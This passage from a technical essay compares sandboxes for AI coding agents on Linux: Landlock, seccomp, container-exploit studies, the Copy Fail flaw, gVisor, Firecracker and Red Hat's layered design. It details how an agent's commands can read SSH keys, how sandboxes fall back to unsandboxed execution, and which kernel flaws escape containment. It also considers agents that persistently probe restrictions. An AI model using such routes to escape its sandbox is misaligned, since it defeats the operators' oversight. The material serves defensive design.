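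The limits on memory and processes are weaker than a cgroup's because the supervisor counts memory requests and can miss some kinds of growth. Wang and Zheng consider these limits adequate for buggy programs but recommend cgroups for hostile ones.

Salaün is sceptical of supervisors in general, because a program outside the kernel can incorrectly predict what the kernel will do, or lose a race with the process it watches. Sandlock limits this risk by giving the supervisor only the checks that Landlock and seccomp can't make. Those still include every rule about a particular host, which may be the most important rules for a coding agent.

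### What coding agents use

Two other tools confine a whole agent. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs the agent in a container with further restrictions inside, so the host needs a container system. Nono is an open-source launcher that applies Landlock before starting the agent. The entries for Claude Code and Codex are based on their documentation from May and June 2026.

| Tool | Layers on Linux | What it wraps | Default state | If a layer is missing |
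|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Bubblewrap, a network proxy, and an optional seccomp filter for Unix sockets | Shell commands and their descendants | Off until the user enables it | Warns and runs commands without the sandbox, unless a setting makes it refuse |
| Codex | Bubblewrap, no_new_privs and a seccomp network filter | Commands and their descendants | On | Uses its own copy of bubblewrap; warns at startup if it can't create user namespaces |
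| OpenShell | Container, Landlock, seccomp, a network namespace and a proxy | The whole agent | On for agents started through it | Continues without Landlock by default; a setting makes it refuse |
| Nono | Landlock | The whole agent | On for programs started through it | Designed to refuse to start without Landlock |
| Sandlock | Landlock, seccomp and a supervisor | One command, or a harness that confines itself with the fixed rules | On for programs started through it | Refuses to run below Landlock version 6 |

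On macOS, Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt, a sandbox that comes with the operating system. On Windows, Codex has its own sandbox, while Claude Code's sandbox works only inside WSL2, which runs a Linux kernel under Windows.

Descriptions of Codex differ on what happens without bubblewrap. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026), an independent guide, lists Landlock as the fallback, even on kernels older than 5.13, but that can't be right for those kernels because Landlock was introduced in 5.13. The newer version of the *linux sandbox* README says that Codex falls back to its bundled copy of bubblewrap and uses Landlock only if the user asks for it. It also says that Codex rejects sandboxed commands on WSL1, the older version of Windows Subsystem for Linux, which can't run bubblewrap.

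Codex warns about user namespaces at startup to spare the user a sandbox failure later. That suggests commands would fail rather than run unconfined, though this isn't explicit in the README. Claude Code's default is riskier because if a developer enables the sandbox and later moves to a machine without bubblewrap, Claude Code shows a warning and then runs the agent's commands unsandboxed. Anthropic recommends the stricter setting for organisations that require sandboxing.

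The user can also leave the sandbox deliberately. If a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model may ask to run it again outside, and the user normally has to approve. An organisation can disable this option, but it can't stop developers from adding to the list of programs that always run outside the sandbox, because Claude Code combines the developer's list with the organisation's. Docker commands don't work inside the sandbox, so developers are likely to add them. According to *running codex safely*, OpenAI permits its own staff to use only Codex's two sandboxed modes.

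Attempt (a) succeeds under Claude Code's defaults, as it does under Codex's. Commands may read almost every file on the computer, including SSH keys, unless the user explicitly blocks the directories that contain them. Commands also inherit the harness's environment variables, which often contain passwords and access tokens. File rules can't protect these variables, because they are already in a process's memory when it starts. Claude Code has a separate setting that removes Anthropic's and cloud providers' credentials from the environment.

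### Eighty-four percent fewer prompts

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in the company's internal use. Without the sandbox, Claude Code prompts the user before most commands, but sandboxing lets most of them run without a prompt because the operating system limits what they can reach.

The figure measures convenience. Turning off the prompts without adding a sandbox would have reduced their number even more. The figure doesn't count attacks, accidents or blocked actions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many people or sessions it covers.

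Fewer prompts could plausibly improve safety, since someone who sees one prompt where there used to be six may be less likely to approve it out of habit. Anthropic makes this argument but gives no data for it. A test could include some harmful commands among the requests and compare how many people approve them with and without the sandbox.

The same article says that a compromised Claude Code "can't steal your SSH keys", but Anthropic's later documentation says that the default settings let commands read the keys and that the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary". With those settings, the keys are safe only while the network restrictions hold and the developer hasn't approved a site that an attacker can also use, such as GitHub.

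## Which layer has stopped which attack?

In *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security*, Lin, Lei and colleagues (2018) ran 88 published attacks against Docker containers and identified which kernel mechanisms blocked those that tried to gain root. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, repeats their conclusion that capabilities, seccomp and mandatory access control (MAC) do more against such attacks than namespaces and cgroups. In April 2026, however, a kernel flaw called Copy Fail bypassed all of these mechanisms in Docker's default configuration. The most complete fix Docker could offer relied on MAC, which had blocked few attacks in the 2018 study.

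### From 400 exploits to 88

On 20 October 2017, Lin and colleagues collected Linux exploits, programs that each take advantage of a particular flaw, from the public database Exploit-db. They took the newest 100 from each of four categories: web applications, remote attacks, local attacks and denial of service. After they removed those unlikely to work in a container, such as attacks on web browsers, 223 remained.

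Of these, 41 failed even on ordinary Linux, mostly because the vulnerable software was no longer available or the exploit didn't work. The researchers kept every working exploit that tried to gain root. Among the other working exploits, they kept only one from each group of similar attacks, which left 88 exploits in total.

The researchers tried each exploit on ordinary Linux and again with a Docker 17.09.1 container in its default configuration. They put vulnerable web applications, servers and libraries inside the container and attacked them from outside, but ran kernel exploits from inside it.

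| What the exploit achieves | Worked on ordinary Linux | Worked with a default container |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks sensitive information | 6 | 5 |
| Takes remote control of a program | 31 | 31 |
| Denies service | 15 | 11 |
| Gains root (privilege escalation) | 37 | 4 |
| All exploits | 88 | 50 |

The rows add up to slightly more than the totals because some exploits have two effects.

Fifty of the 88 exploits (56.82 percent) succeeded, but most of the 50 weren't attempts to escape the container. All 31 remote-control exploits took over a program inside the container, which a container isn't designed to prevent. They matter little for confining an AI agent, because its tool process can already run any code there. The relevant exploits are the 37 that attacked the kernel from inside the container, like attempt (d) in the /work example. Six of them worked, four by gaining root and two by denying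 service.

Docker sets no limits on memory or processor time by default. When Lin and colleagues added limits, five more denial-of-service attacks failed.

### Thirty-seven attempts to gain root

Of the 37 privilege-escalation exploits, 30 attacked the kernel. Only four of the 37 worked in a default container. Another seven worked once the container had CAP_NET_ADMIN, the capability for configuring networks. Lin and colleagues count all 11 as successful because they expect real containers will often need this capability.

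They then studied each exploit's code, ran it under a debugger and noted every mechanism that blocked it. Counting their results row by row gives these totals:

| Mechanism | Exploits it blocked | Exploits that it alone blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 30 | 18 |
| Seccomp | 11 | 2 |
| Namespaces | 8 | 0 |
| MAC | 5 | 0 |
| Cgroups | 1 | 0 |

Capabilities, seccomp and mandatory access control together blocked 32 of the 37 exploits (86 percent). With CAP_NET_ADMIN granted, they blocked 25 (68 percent). Namespaces and cgroups together blocked 8 (22 percent).

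The exploits counted as blocked by capabilities fall into two groups. Seven couldn't use the flawed code without CAP_NET_ADMIN. The other 23 were blocked by the container's bounding set, which limits the capabilities any program can gain when it starts. An attacker who hijacked a setuid program in the container could become root there, but only with Docker's 14 default capabilities instead of the 38 that Linux had at the time.

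The 11 successful exploits avoided this limit by taking control of the kernel and making it give their process root's full credentials. Lin and colleagues added a check of fewer than ten lines to the kernel function that assigns credentials, to block such changes inside containers. It stopped all 11 exploits and barely slowed the system. But they acknowledge that an attacker with enough control over the kernel could change the credentials without calling that function.

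### How one setting can undo two layers

Thirteen of the 37 exploits ran into more than one mechanism. This looks like redundancy, but often it isn't.

Three exploits for the kernel flaw Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195) could gain root on the host if the container could see the host's password file or had every capability. Namespaces hid the file and the bounding set withheld the capabilities, and both had to be set correctly to stop the exploits. Other exploits had to mount a file system. Docker's seccomp filter and AppArmor profile each blocked this, and the exploit the researchers examined worked only when both allowed it.

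If each setting is correct on 90 percent of hosts and mistakes are independent, a container that needs both settings is safe on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of hosts, while a container that needs only one of the two is safe on 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99 percent. Both have two layers, so the number of layers is a poor measure of how safe a container is.

Mistakes also aren't independent, because a generous capability set can undo a strict seccomp filter. Docker's filter allowed the bpf system call, which loads small programs into the kernel, only if the container had CAP_SYS_ADMIN, and it allowed ptrace only with a different capability. An administrator who granted CAP_SYS_ADMIN for some other reason therefore also allowed bpf, without changing the filter.

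One exploit needed a vulnerable USB device, but the container's file tree and its cgroup both blocked access to it. Docker's option for adding a device to a container removes both obstacles.

A software flaw can disable protections, just as a bad setting can. A BuildKit flaw that Docker fixed in version 29.6.1 switched off both seccomp and AppArmor.

Sometimes one layer makes another more precise. In *BEACON*, Kang, Marin and colleagues (2025) give the example of raw sockets, which a compromised container can use to attack its neighbours. A seccomp filter that refused the socket call would stop this but also break most programs that use the network. Removing CAP_NET_RAW blocks only raw sockets.

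These examples show that layers can depend on one another. None of these studies measured how often such a dependence has let a real attacker through.

### How well the 2018 figures have aged

The exploits date from 2016 and 2017, and the researchers had to run some of them on even older Linux distributions. The kernel has since gained new interfaces, including io_uring, that none of these exploits could have used. Of the 37 cases, five exploit Dirty COW and four exploit one other flaw, so a single restriction that blocks either flaw could change the percentages noticeably.

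Lin and colleagues tested Docker's policies rather than everything each mechanism can do. MAC blocked only five exploits because the default policies of the time mainly restricted mounts. Docker's default containers also didn't use user namespaces, so the low score for namespaces leaves out the kind that stopped most of the escapes in the study by Reeves and colleagues. That study covered flaws in container software instead of the kernel. Which layer stops the most attacks depends heavily on the attacks in the sample.

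Each test also ran a fixed program that either worked or failed, so the results apply more to ready-made exploits in injected instructions than to a model that keeps trying different ways around a restriction.

I would still trust its largest difference.

Capabilities blocked nearly three times as many exploits as seccomp, including 18 that nothing else stopped. Giving a container extra capabilities was therefore clearly a bad idea in 2018, and nothing since suggests that this has changed.

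### What later studies tested

Haq, Nguyen and colleagues review many container defences, including Lin's, in *A Comprehensive Analysis and Evaluation of Docker Container Attack and Defense Mechanisms* (2024). In their own experiments, they test two detection methods using 51 vulnerabilities. They don't run exploits against capabilities, seccomp and MAC, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the 2018 ranking.

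The first experiment tested four scanners, which search a container's image for software with known flaws. The best two, Trivy and Grype, each found 42.2 percent of the vulnerabilities that the researchers could test. Combining scanners raised this only to 46.7 percent.

The second study tested programs that learn what a container's system calls normally look like and raise an alarm when the pattern changes. The best detected around 80 percent of attacks when their training data came from the same collection as the test, and about 20 percentage points fewer on a new collection. One method that trained only on normal behaviour caught 62 percent of attacks but raised false alarms on 54 percent of harmless activity. A coding agent would probably be even harder to monitor this way because its tasks keep changing.

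Kang and colleagues' tool, BEACON, runs a container under many settings and workloads, records the system calls and capabilities it uses, and writes a policy that allows little else. Across 45 known vulnerabilities, these policies protected 87 percent of containers on average, against 60 percent for policies based on analysing the program's code. Kang and colleagues left out MAC because its rules need more work for each deployment. They also left out general-purpose images such as Ubuntu and Python, the kind a coding agent needs, arguing that nobody can write a tight policy for such an image without knowing what it will run.

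Some AI sandboxes lack Docker's usual layers. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined five products in their default configurations. It found that Daytona, the only one built on ordinary containers, had no seccomp filter on any thread of the container's initial process. Eleven of 14 kernel features with a history of serious flaws were reachable. A reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable, but Lin's results for default Docker containers don't carry over to a container without the filter.

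### Copy Fail

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is a flaw in the part of the kernel that lets programs use the kernel's encryption code through AF_ALG sockets. According to the University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), a researcher at the security company Theori found it using AI-assisted analysis and reported it on 23 March 2026. Kernel developers committed a fix on 1 April. When the flaw became public on 29 April, many distributions had not shipped the fix, and a working exploit appeared within a day.

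The flaw let an ordinary user change the kernel's in-memory copy of any file they could read. The file on disk stayed the same, so tools that check files for tampering did not detect the change.

None of the usual layers stopped this in a default container:

- **Capabilities** made no difference, because the attack required none.
- **Namespaces** give each container its own file tree, but the kernel keeps one shared cache of file contents for the whole host. A change made in one container could affect the host and other containers that used the same file.
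- **Seccomp and AppArmor** could have refused AF_ALG sockets, but Docker's default profiles allowed them.

This is attempt (d) in the /work example. The tool process opens no forbidden file for writing and makes no network connection, yet it can alter system programs that it should only be able to read. Su and Wen's guarantee that writes(P) ⊆ W then fails, and making those programs read-only doesn't prevent it. The no_new_privs flag would stop the process from becoming root through an altered setuid program, but other users and containers could still run the altered program.

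### Docker's repairs, release by release

Docker released version 29.4.2 on 1 May, two days after the disclosure. Its seccomp filter blocked any socket call that used the AF_ALG address family. Programs could also open AF_ALG sockets through socketcall, an old 32-bit call, but a seccomp filter can't read the address family passed to it. Docker therefore blocked socketcall entirely, assuming that only very old programs still needed it.

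That assumption was wrong. Docker found that older 32-bit C libraries use socketcall for all networking, as does every 32-bit program written in Go. SteamCMD, a tool for installing game servers, stopped working, and so did some Windows programs running under Wine.

Docker offered affected users a profile that allowed socketcall again, and warned that containers using it remained open to Copy Fail. One user's workaround, in *Docker 29.4.2 breaks SteamCMD in AMP containers with CreateBoundSocket error + FIX*, also allowed AF_ALG. The post correctly points out that seccomp was still enabled, but the filter no longer protected against Copy Fail, so checking only that a filter was active would have missed the problem.

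Version 29.4.3 followed on 6 May. It allowed socketcall again, kept the seccomp rule for the ordinary socket call, and added rules against AF_ALG to Docker's AppArmor and SELinux policies. These rules cover both routes because the routes meet inside the kernel:

```text
socket      ->  seccomp sees the family    ->  kernel creates  ->  AppArmor or SELinux
socketcall  ->  seccomp sees only a pointer ->  the socket          sees the family
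```

Whichever call the program makes, the kernel has to work out the address family before it creates the socket. It then calls the LSM hook for socket creation, where AppArmor or SELinux can refuse AF_ALG without blocking other sockets, so the 32-bit programs could keep their networking.

The table shows what Docker's defaults did on a host without the kernel fix.

| Docker version and host | AF_ALG through socket | AF_ALG through socketcall |
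|---|---|---|
| Before 29.4.2, any host | Allowed | Allowed |
| 29.4.2, any host with seccomp | Refused | Refused, along with all other uses of socketcall |
| 29.4.3, AppArmor active | Refused | Refused |
| 29.4.3, SELinux active and enabled in Docker, with the new rule loaded | Refused | Refused |
| 29.4.3, SELinux active but not enabled in Docker | Refused | Allowed |
| 29.4.3, neither module | Refused | Allowed |

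Docker's SELinux support is off by default, so an administrator could see SELinux enforcing on the host and wrongly conclude that the new rule protected the containers (fifth row). Before Docker 29.4.3, restarting Docker after an upgrade didn't update its default AppArmor profile, and the administrator had to reboot the machine to update it.

The same gap existed for AF_VSOCK, a socket family for communicating with virtual machines. Docker's filter already blocked containers from opening these sockets through the socket call, but containers could still open them through socketcall until version 29.8.0 added AppArmor and SELinux rules on 3 September.

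Docker could have blocked the socket call, the ordinary route to AF_ALG, years before it did. In *Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile*, Cormack (2016) wrote a rule that allowed only five socket families, excluding AF_ALG, explaining that developers were less likely to have checked the obscure families properly. Docker withdrew the rule because of a separate system call, socketcall. In hindsight this was a mistake, since even a partial block would have stopped exploits that used only the socket call. Docker blocked obsolete socket families in both its seccomp and AppArmor profiles in version 29.10.0, on 16 November 2026.

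### Why the ranking changed

In 2018, capabilities blocked 30 of 37 exploits, while mandatory access control (MAC) blocked none on its own. Capabilities did nothing against Copy Fail in 2026, when MAC was the only layer that could close both routes without breaking 32-bit networking.

The evidence for capabilities comes from a systematic test, though an old one, while the evidence here for MAC comes from a single flaw, Copy Fail. In CrackArmor, disclosed only weeks earlier, AppArmor itself was the problem. Copy Fail can't show that MAC usually matters more than capabilities, but one example is enough to show that a check on the object the kernel creates can cover routes that a check on the system call misses.

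Even that check helped only after someone knew what to forbid. Many hosts were running AppArmor before 29 April, but it allowed the attack because nobody had written the rule to block it.

### A host with neither module

On a host without AppArmor or SELinux, Docker's default settings still left socketcall open after version 29.4.3. Docker says the real remedy is to update the kernel. When it published its account on 27 May, Debian and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 had a fixed kernel. Ubuntu did not, but it has AppArmor by default.

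An administrator who couldn't update the kernel could stop it from loading the affected encryption code. This works only if the distribution ships that code as a separate module, since an administrator can't unload code built into the kernel.

The other option was a stricter seccomp filter. The five-line example earlier would have blocked both routes, because it kills any process that makes a 32-bit call and allows only three socket families. Docker can't make this filter its default without breaking programs such as SteamCMD, but a company building a sandbox for a coding agent usually can, because it knows the agent rarely needs 32-bit programs and it can accept an occasional failed build.

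This works for Copy Fail because few programs need AF_ALG. Kang and colleagues cite an earlier flaw in waitid, which ordinary programs call to wait for their child processes. Two of the four exploits that gained root in Lin's default containers used that flaw, and none of the five mechanisms stopped them.

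## What if the shared kernel fails?

The waitid flaw let exploits past every mechanism because the kernel implements them all. It stores a process's capability sets, seccomp filters, namespaces, Landlock rules and SELinux label in its own memory, and it runs the code that checks them. An attacker who can change that memory can give a process new capabilities, remove its filter or skip the checks.

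If the shared kernel fails, several layers can fail at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, as when two emergency pumps share a power cable. However many layers a sandbox has, the chance that all of them fail is at least the chance that an attacker takes over the kernel. The developers of gVisor, a Google sandbox that gives programs a substitute kernel, describe a process behind such layers as "only one system call away from host compromise".

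### Keeping a process away from the flaw

A seccomp filter or MAC rule can still prevent the takeover by stopping the process from reaching the flawed code, even if the person who wrote the rule didn't know about the flaw.

Januscape, which became public in July 2026, is a flaw in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. Processes on the host normally reach KVM through the device file /dev/kvm. On Ubuntu, only root and one group of users may write to that file. According to Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, ordinary containers aren't a concern because they can't start virtual machines with KVM. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux, any user may write to /dev/kvm, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that the flaw could therefore let an ordinary user become root.

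Leaving code out of the kernel also prevents attacks on flaws in that code. For example, Amazon Linux doesn't provide the kernel module that contains Fragnesia, a flaw related to Copy Fail (AWS, 2026).

*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites research that found that only 3 percent of kernel bugs were in frequently used code. Blocking access to the rest of the kernel's code would remove most of the danger, but a coding agent needs much of it. A trivial program makes 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224, plus 52 kinds of ioctl, a catch-all call for device-specific requests. An agent that runs compilers and package managers is closer to the Ubuntu installation.

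Both gVisor and Firecracker respond by putting a second kernel between the tool process and the host's.

### gVisor: a kernel that runs as an ordinary program

gVisor's main component, the Sentry, reimplements Linux's system calls, file handling, networking and process management in the programming language Go. To the host, the Sentry is an ordinary process. Suppose the agent's Python interpreter reads /work/test.py inside gVisor:

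1. The interpreter makes a read call.
2. gVisor intercepts the call before the host kernel can carry it out. By default it uses seccomp for this, to redirect every call instead of deciding which ones to allow.
3. The Sentry finds the open file in its own tables.
4. If it needs data from the host, the Sentry makes its own read call, using a file that a helper process called the Gofer has made available to it.
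5. The Sentry returns the data to the interpreter.

Many calls never reach step 4. For example, if the interpreter requests its process ID, the Sentry returns it from its own process list without calling the host.

To escape through a system call, an attacker first has to take over the Sentry, which is written in Go, a language that prevents most of the memory errors that let attackers take over a kernel written in C. The attacker then has only the Sentry's rights on the host, where a seccomp filter normally stops it from starting programs or making network connections. To get further, the attacker needs a flaw in the host kernel, and the same bug is unlikely to affect both because the Sentry and the host kernel share no code. The second flaw also has to be reachable through the system calls that the filter still allows. The code behind Copy Fail, for instance, should be out of reach, because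 the Sentry normally can't create sockets on the host.

gVisor's introduction for security researchers concludes that an escape requires flaws in both kernels. That is a little too strong. As gVisor's *Security Model* acknowledges, some past flaws required no system call at all, only the ability to run instructions on the processor. The Sentry doesn't intercept ordinary instructions, so it can't block such attacks, and it offers little protection against leaks through the processor's timing.

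The Sentry's rights also depend on the configuration. With the directfs option, it can open host files directly, within the directories the Gofer has given it. Edera, which sells a competing product, says current versions use directfs by default. Directfs makes file access faster but gives an attacker who controls the Sentry more access to the host.

According to gVisor, moving between the sandbox and the host has relatively high overhead, so some workloads run more slowly. Programs also can't use kernel features that the Sentry lacks. Because the slowdown depends on the workload, a team choosing a sandbox for its agent should time its own builds and tests. Setting up gVisor's network requires root, but an ordinary user can run it with networking off, which would be enough for many test runs.

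### Firecracker: a kernel inside a virtual machine

Amazon built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs short programs from many customers on shared servers. Firecracker creates microVMs, virtual machines with very few virtual devices. Each microVM has its own Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. KVM, in the host kernel, uses the processor's virtualization features to run the guest, and a Firecracker process on the host imitates the guest's disk and network card.

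The same read of /work/test.py now goes as follows:

1. The interpreter makes a read call, and the guest kernel receives it.
2. If the guest kernel has the file in memory, it returns the data. The host plays no part.
3. Otherwise, the guest kernel puts a request for a disk block in a queue and signals its virtual disk.
4. The signal interrupts the guest, and KVM passes the request to Firecracker. Browserbase describes the same sequence for the virtual network card.
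5. Firecracker reads the block from a disk image on the host and places it in the guest's memory.

Firecracker handles numbered blocks and never interprets file names. Agache and colleagues chose this design because file systems are large and complex, and sharing one with the guest would expose much more of the host kernel. But to repair the failing test, the user has to copy /work into a disk image and copy the repair back out. Fedora Magazine describes a more convenient arrangement for coding agents, in which a different microVM program shares the project directory directly. It warns that this isn't a "bulletproof boundary" and recommends a full or cloud-based virtual machine for dangerous software.

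Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* points out that a microVM has the same hardware boundary as any other KVM virtual machine, and argues for choosing a sandbox by how much code one has to trust. In 2020 Firecracker had about 50,000 lines, against more than 1.4 million for QEMU, the program usually used to run KVM virtual machines. KVM added another 120,000. Firecracker and KVM together are far smaller than the whole Linux kernel, but still in the range that Anderson considered too big to verify.

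### Why Firecracker needs a sandbox of its own

An agent in a microVM may already be root there, or may become root through a flaw in the guest kernel. Being root in the guest gives it no rights on the host. To gain those, it has to exploit a flaw in Firecracker or KVM.

If the flaw is in Firecracker, the attacker gains control of an ordinary process on the host, and everything in the earlier sections applies to it. A program called the jailer therefore confines Firecracker before the guest starts. It gives Firecracker its own small file tree and separate process and network namespaces, removes its privileges, and installs a seccomp filter that allows 24 system calls and 30 kinds of ioctl. This filter would be too strict for a shell, but Firecracker does only a few repetitive jobs, so its developers can list the calls it needs.

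This precaution guards against real flaws. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a flaw in Firecracker's optional PCI device code that could let a root user in a guest crash Firecracker or, under further conditions, run code on the host. The default device code wasn't affected. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a flaw in the jailer that could, in some circumstances, let a user overwrite files on the host.

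A flaw in KVM is worse, because KVM is part of the host kernel and an attacker who controls it can bypass the jailer. Security researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed three such flaws in the summer of 2026. ITScape, disclosed in June, was the first publicly demonstrated escape from a KVM guest to the host on Arm processors. Januscape followed in July for Intel and AMD processors, and Zapscape in August. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the demonstrated Zapscape exploit can run commands on the host as root.

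Januscape and Zapscape threaten the host only if it lets guests run their own virtual machines (nested virtualization). An agent repairing a test doesn't need that, so the host should turn it off. But a company that runs Firecracker inside a rented cloud virtual machine needs nesting. The training site iximiuz Labs disabled it because of such flaws and had to suspend its course *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer*. gVisor's default mode doesn't need virtualization, so it would still work with nesting disabled.

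The table lists what an attacker in control of the tool process must defeat to reach the host, leaving aside attacks on the processor.

| Sandbox | First obstacle | Second obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host kernel, through any call the filter allows | None |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The host kernel, through the few calls the Sentry may make |
| MicroVM, through Firecracker | Firecracker, usually after gaining root in the guest | The host kernel, through 24 system calls, or a flaw in the jailer |
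| MicroVM, through KVM | KVM, usually after gaining root in the guest | None |

The last row shows that common-cause failure is still possible with a microVM. A flaw in KVM can defeat everything on the host, but an attacker has much less code in which to find one.

### What a microVM costs

Agache and colleagues measured Firecracker on a 48-core server in 2020:

| Measurement | Server hardware or host | Firecracker |
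|---|---|---|
| Small disk reads per second | Over 340,000 | About 13,000 |
| Data received over one network connection | 44 Gb/s | 16 Gb/s |
| Extra memory per virtual machine | | About 3 MB |
| Time to start | | As little as 125 to 150 ms |

QEMU needed about 131 MB of extra memory per machine. The short start time also depends on removing unnecessary drivers from the kernel, since Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer to start.

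For a coding agent, most of this is tolerable. A harness can start one microVM for a whole session instead of one for each command, and the network is fast enough for any package download. Slow disk reads are the main problem, because a compiler that opens thousands of small source files will be slower on its first run. After that, the guest kernel can keep the files in memory. Agache and colleagues traced the slow reads to Firecracker handling disk requests one at a time and expected to fix this, so a current version may read faster.

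### Letting the sandbox use a GPU

Both designs give the tool process simple, general-purpose substitutes for the host's kernel or devices. A GPU (graphics processor), which some agents need to train or run models, is hard to replace this way because programs control it by sending its driver ioctl requests, and the format of the data in those requests is specific to the device.

In a container, the driver that receives those requests runs in the host kernel. It is a large piece of extra code that a hostile process can attack. Seccomp can't inspect most of what the process sends to it, because the data are in memory.

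gVisor's general rule is not to pass device-specific requests to the host. Its GPU support is an exception: a component called nvproxy forwards a list of approved requests to NVIDIA's driver. A flaw in how the driver handles one of those requests may then be open to attack without any flaw in the Sentry.

Firecracker's developers removed GPU support. Other virtual machine programs can hand a whole graphics card to a guest, which moves the driver into the guest kernel. But the card can read and write memory directly, so the boundary also depends on the hardware that limits which memory the card may use. It also depends on the card's firmware, which could carry something over from one guest to the next.

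The simplest answer is to give the sandbox no GPU. Repairing a test in /work doesn't require one, and the model runs on the inference server's GPUs. If a task needs a GPU, that part can run on a separate machine that holds no secrets.

### Access rules or a separate kernel?

People who build agent sandboxes disagree about how much a second kernel matters. One side argues that agents mostly do harm through ordinary system calls. The first worry in Fedora Magazine's article is that an agent will use the developer's existing access to explore a production cluster or run commands on servers, neither of which requires an exploit. A microVM that contains the SSH key and has an open network does not stop an agent from reading the key (attempt (a)) or connecting to an unknown host (attempt (c)). gVisor's developers similarly say of their own product that a sandbox "is not a substitute for a secure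 architecture".

Others doubt that kernel flaws will stay rare and hard to find. Even before Amazon built Firecracker, it didn't trust a shared kernel to separate its customers, so Lambda used containers only between programs belonging to the same customer. Models have since made attackers stronger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, compromised a hardened simulated company network without human help, by routes nobody had deliberately planted. This makes it hard to assume that an agent can only use flaws people have already found, although it wasn't a test of a Linux sandbox.

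The disagreement is about how likely an agent is to have a working kernel exploit in a given session. A model that mistypes a command won't have one. A malicious repository might supply one, particularly in the days between a bug's disclosure and its repair, as with Copy Fail. A model that spends hours trying to get around a restriction might find its own. Neither side offers a count of incidents by cause, so how much weight to give these cases is a matter of judgement. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) thinks that off-the-shelf sandboxes may be enough for local coding agents, but that cyber evaluations require a whole system of controls and monitoring.

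File and network rules should come first, because they matter in every session and add little overhead. They don't replace a second kernel, since an attacker who takes over the kernel that enforces them can ignore them. A microVM, which provides that second kernel, can now start in a fraction of a second, so overhead is not much of a reason to go without one, at least for unattended work.

### Red Hat's sandbox within a sandbox

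In July 2026, Red Hat published a design that uses both. The outer layer is Kata Containers, which runs each Kubernetes pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Inside it, NVIDIA's OpenShell restricts the agent. Each part has a different job:

- **OpenShell's network proxy** should catch an agent that tries to send secrets out. It refuses every connection that the policy doesn't list, and can check which program is connecting and what kind of web request it is making.
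- **Landlock** should keep the agent away from files it doesn't need.
- **An ordinary user ID and reduced capabilities** limit what the agent can do to the rest of the system in the virtual machine.
- **The virtual machine** should keep a kernel exploit from reaching the host or other pods.

Red Hat set up the same coding agent in three pods, one with only the virtual machine, one with only OpenShell and one with both. It then tried two attacks on each. In the first, the testers assumed that the model had already followed an injected instruction, so they ran a command directly in the pod to send out secrets. In the second, they ran a Copy Fail exploit.

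| Attack | Virtual machine only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send secrets to an outside host | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Use Copy Fail to alter a file outside the pod | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

Red Hat describes the successful Copy Fail attack as compromising the host, but the evidence it gives shows only that another pod on the same machine read the altered file. That is still a serious breach, because the pods are supposed to be isolated from each other.

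The test leaves out an attack that uses a kernel exploit to steal secrets over the network. OpenShell's proxy shares a guest kernel with the agent, and Red Hat acknowledges that a kernel exploit could corrupt the proxy in that arrangement. In the pod with both layers, Copy Fail didn't work even inside the virtual machine, which Red Hat attributes to the way Kata shares files. A different flaw might work there. The attacker could then disable the proxy and send out the agent's secrets without escaping to the host, because the virtual machine doesn't filter network traffic.

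A second set of network rules outside the virtual machine would close this gap, because an attacker who controls only the guest kernel can't change them. A firewall on the host can limit the whole virtual machine to a few addresses. It can't reliably identify which program in the guest opened a connection, or read the path of an encrypted web request, so the proxy inside the guest remains useful for finer rules. Airlock's separate checking machine avoids the problem.

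## What remains of the argument when a layer is missing?

Red Hat's three pods showed what its sandbox loses without the virtual machine or without OpenShell. The same exercise is useful for the laptop with the failing test in /work, because few machines offer every layer. Suppose the launcher can apply four:

- **Capability drop:** the tool process has no capabilities and runs with no_new_privs.
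- **Seccomp:** the five-line filter, extended to refuse io_uring and new namespaces.
- **AppArmor:** the profile that limits the shell to /work, /usr and unix sockets.
- **Landlock and bubblewrap:** a ruleset and a smaller file tree that both leave out the SSH keys, plus an empty network namespace. They count as one layer here because a harness can set up both without administrator rights and they protect mostly the same things.

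The first table shows how each layer does alone, if it works as configured.

| Protection | (a) Read the SSH key | (b) Change the startup file | (c) Connect to an unknown host | (d) Reach a flawed kernel interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds unless it needs privileges the developer lacks |
| Capability drop | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | The same, but setuid programs can't supply the privileges |
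| Seccomp | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails if the filter refuses the call |
| AppArmor | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails if the profile refuses the operation |
| Landlock and bubblewrap | Fails | Fails | Fails | Usually succeeds, unless it needs a device file that bubblewrap hides |

The second table starts with all four layers and removes one at a time.

| Layer removed | What still stops (a), (b) and (c) | What may still stop (d) |
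|---|---|---|
| None | AppArmor; Landlock and bubblewrap | Seccomp, AppArmor, missing privileges, hidden devices |
| Capability drop | AppArmor; Landlock and bubblewrap | Seccomp, AppArmor, hidden devices |
| Seccomp | AppArmor; Landlock and bubblewrap | AppArmor, missing privileges, hidden devices |
| AppArmor | Landlock and bubblewrap | Seccomp, missing privileges, hidden devices |
| Landlock and bubblewrap | AppArmor | Seccomp, AppArmor, missing privileges |

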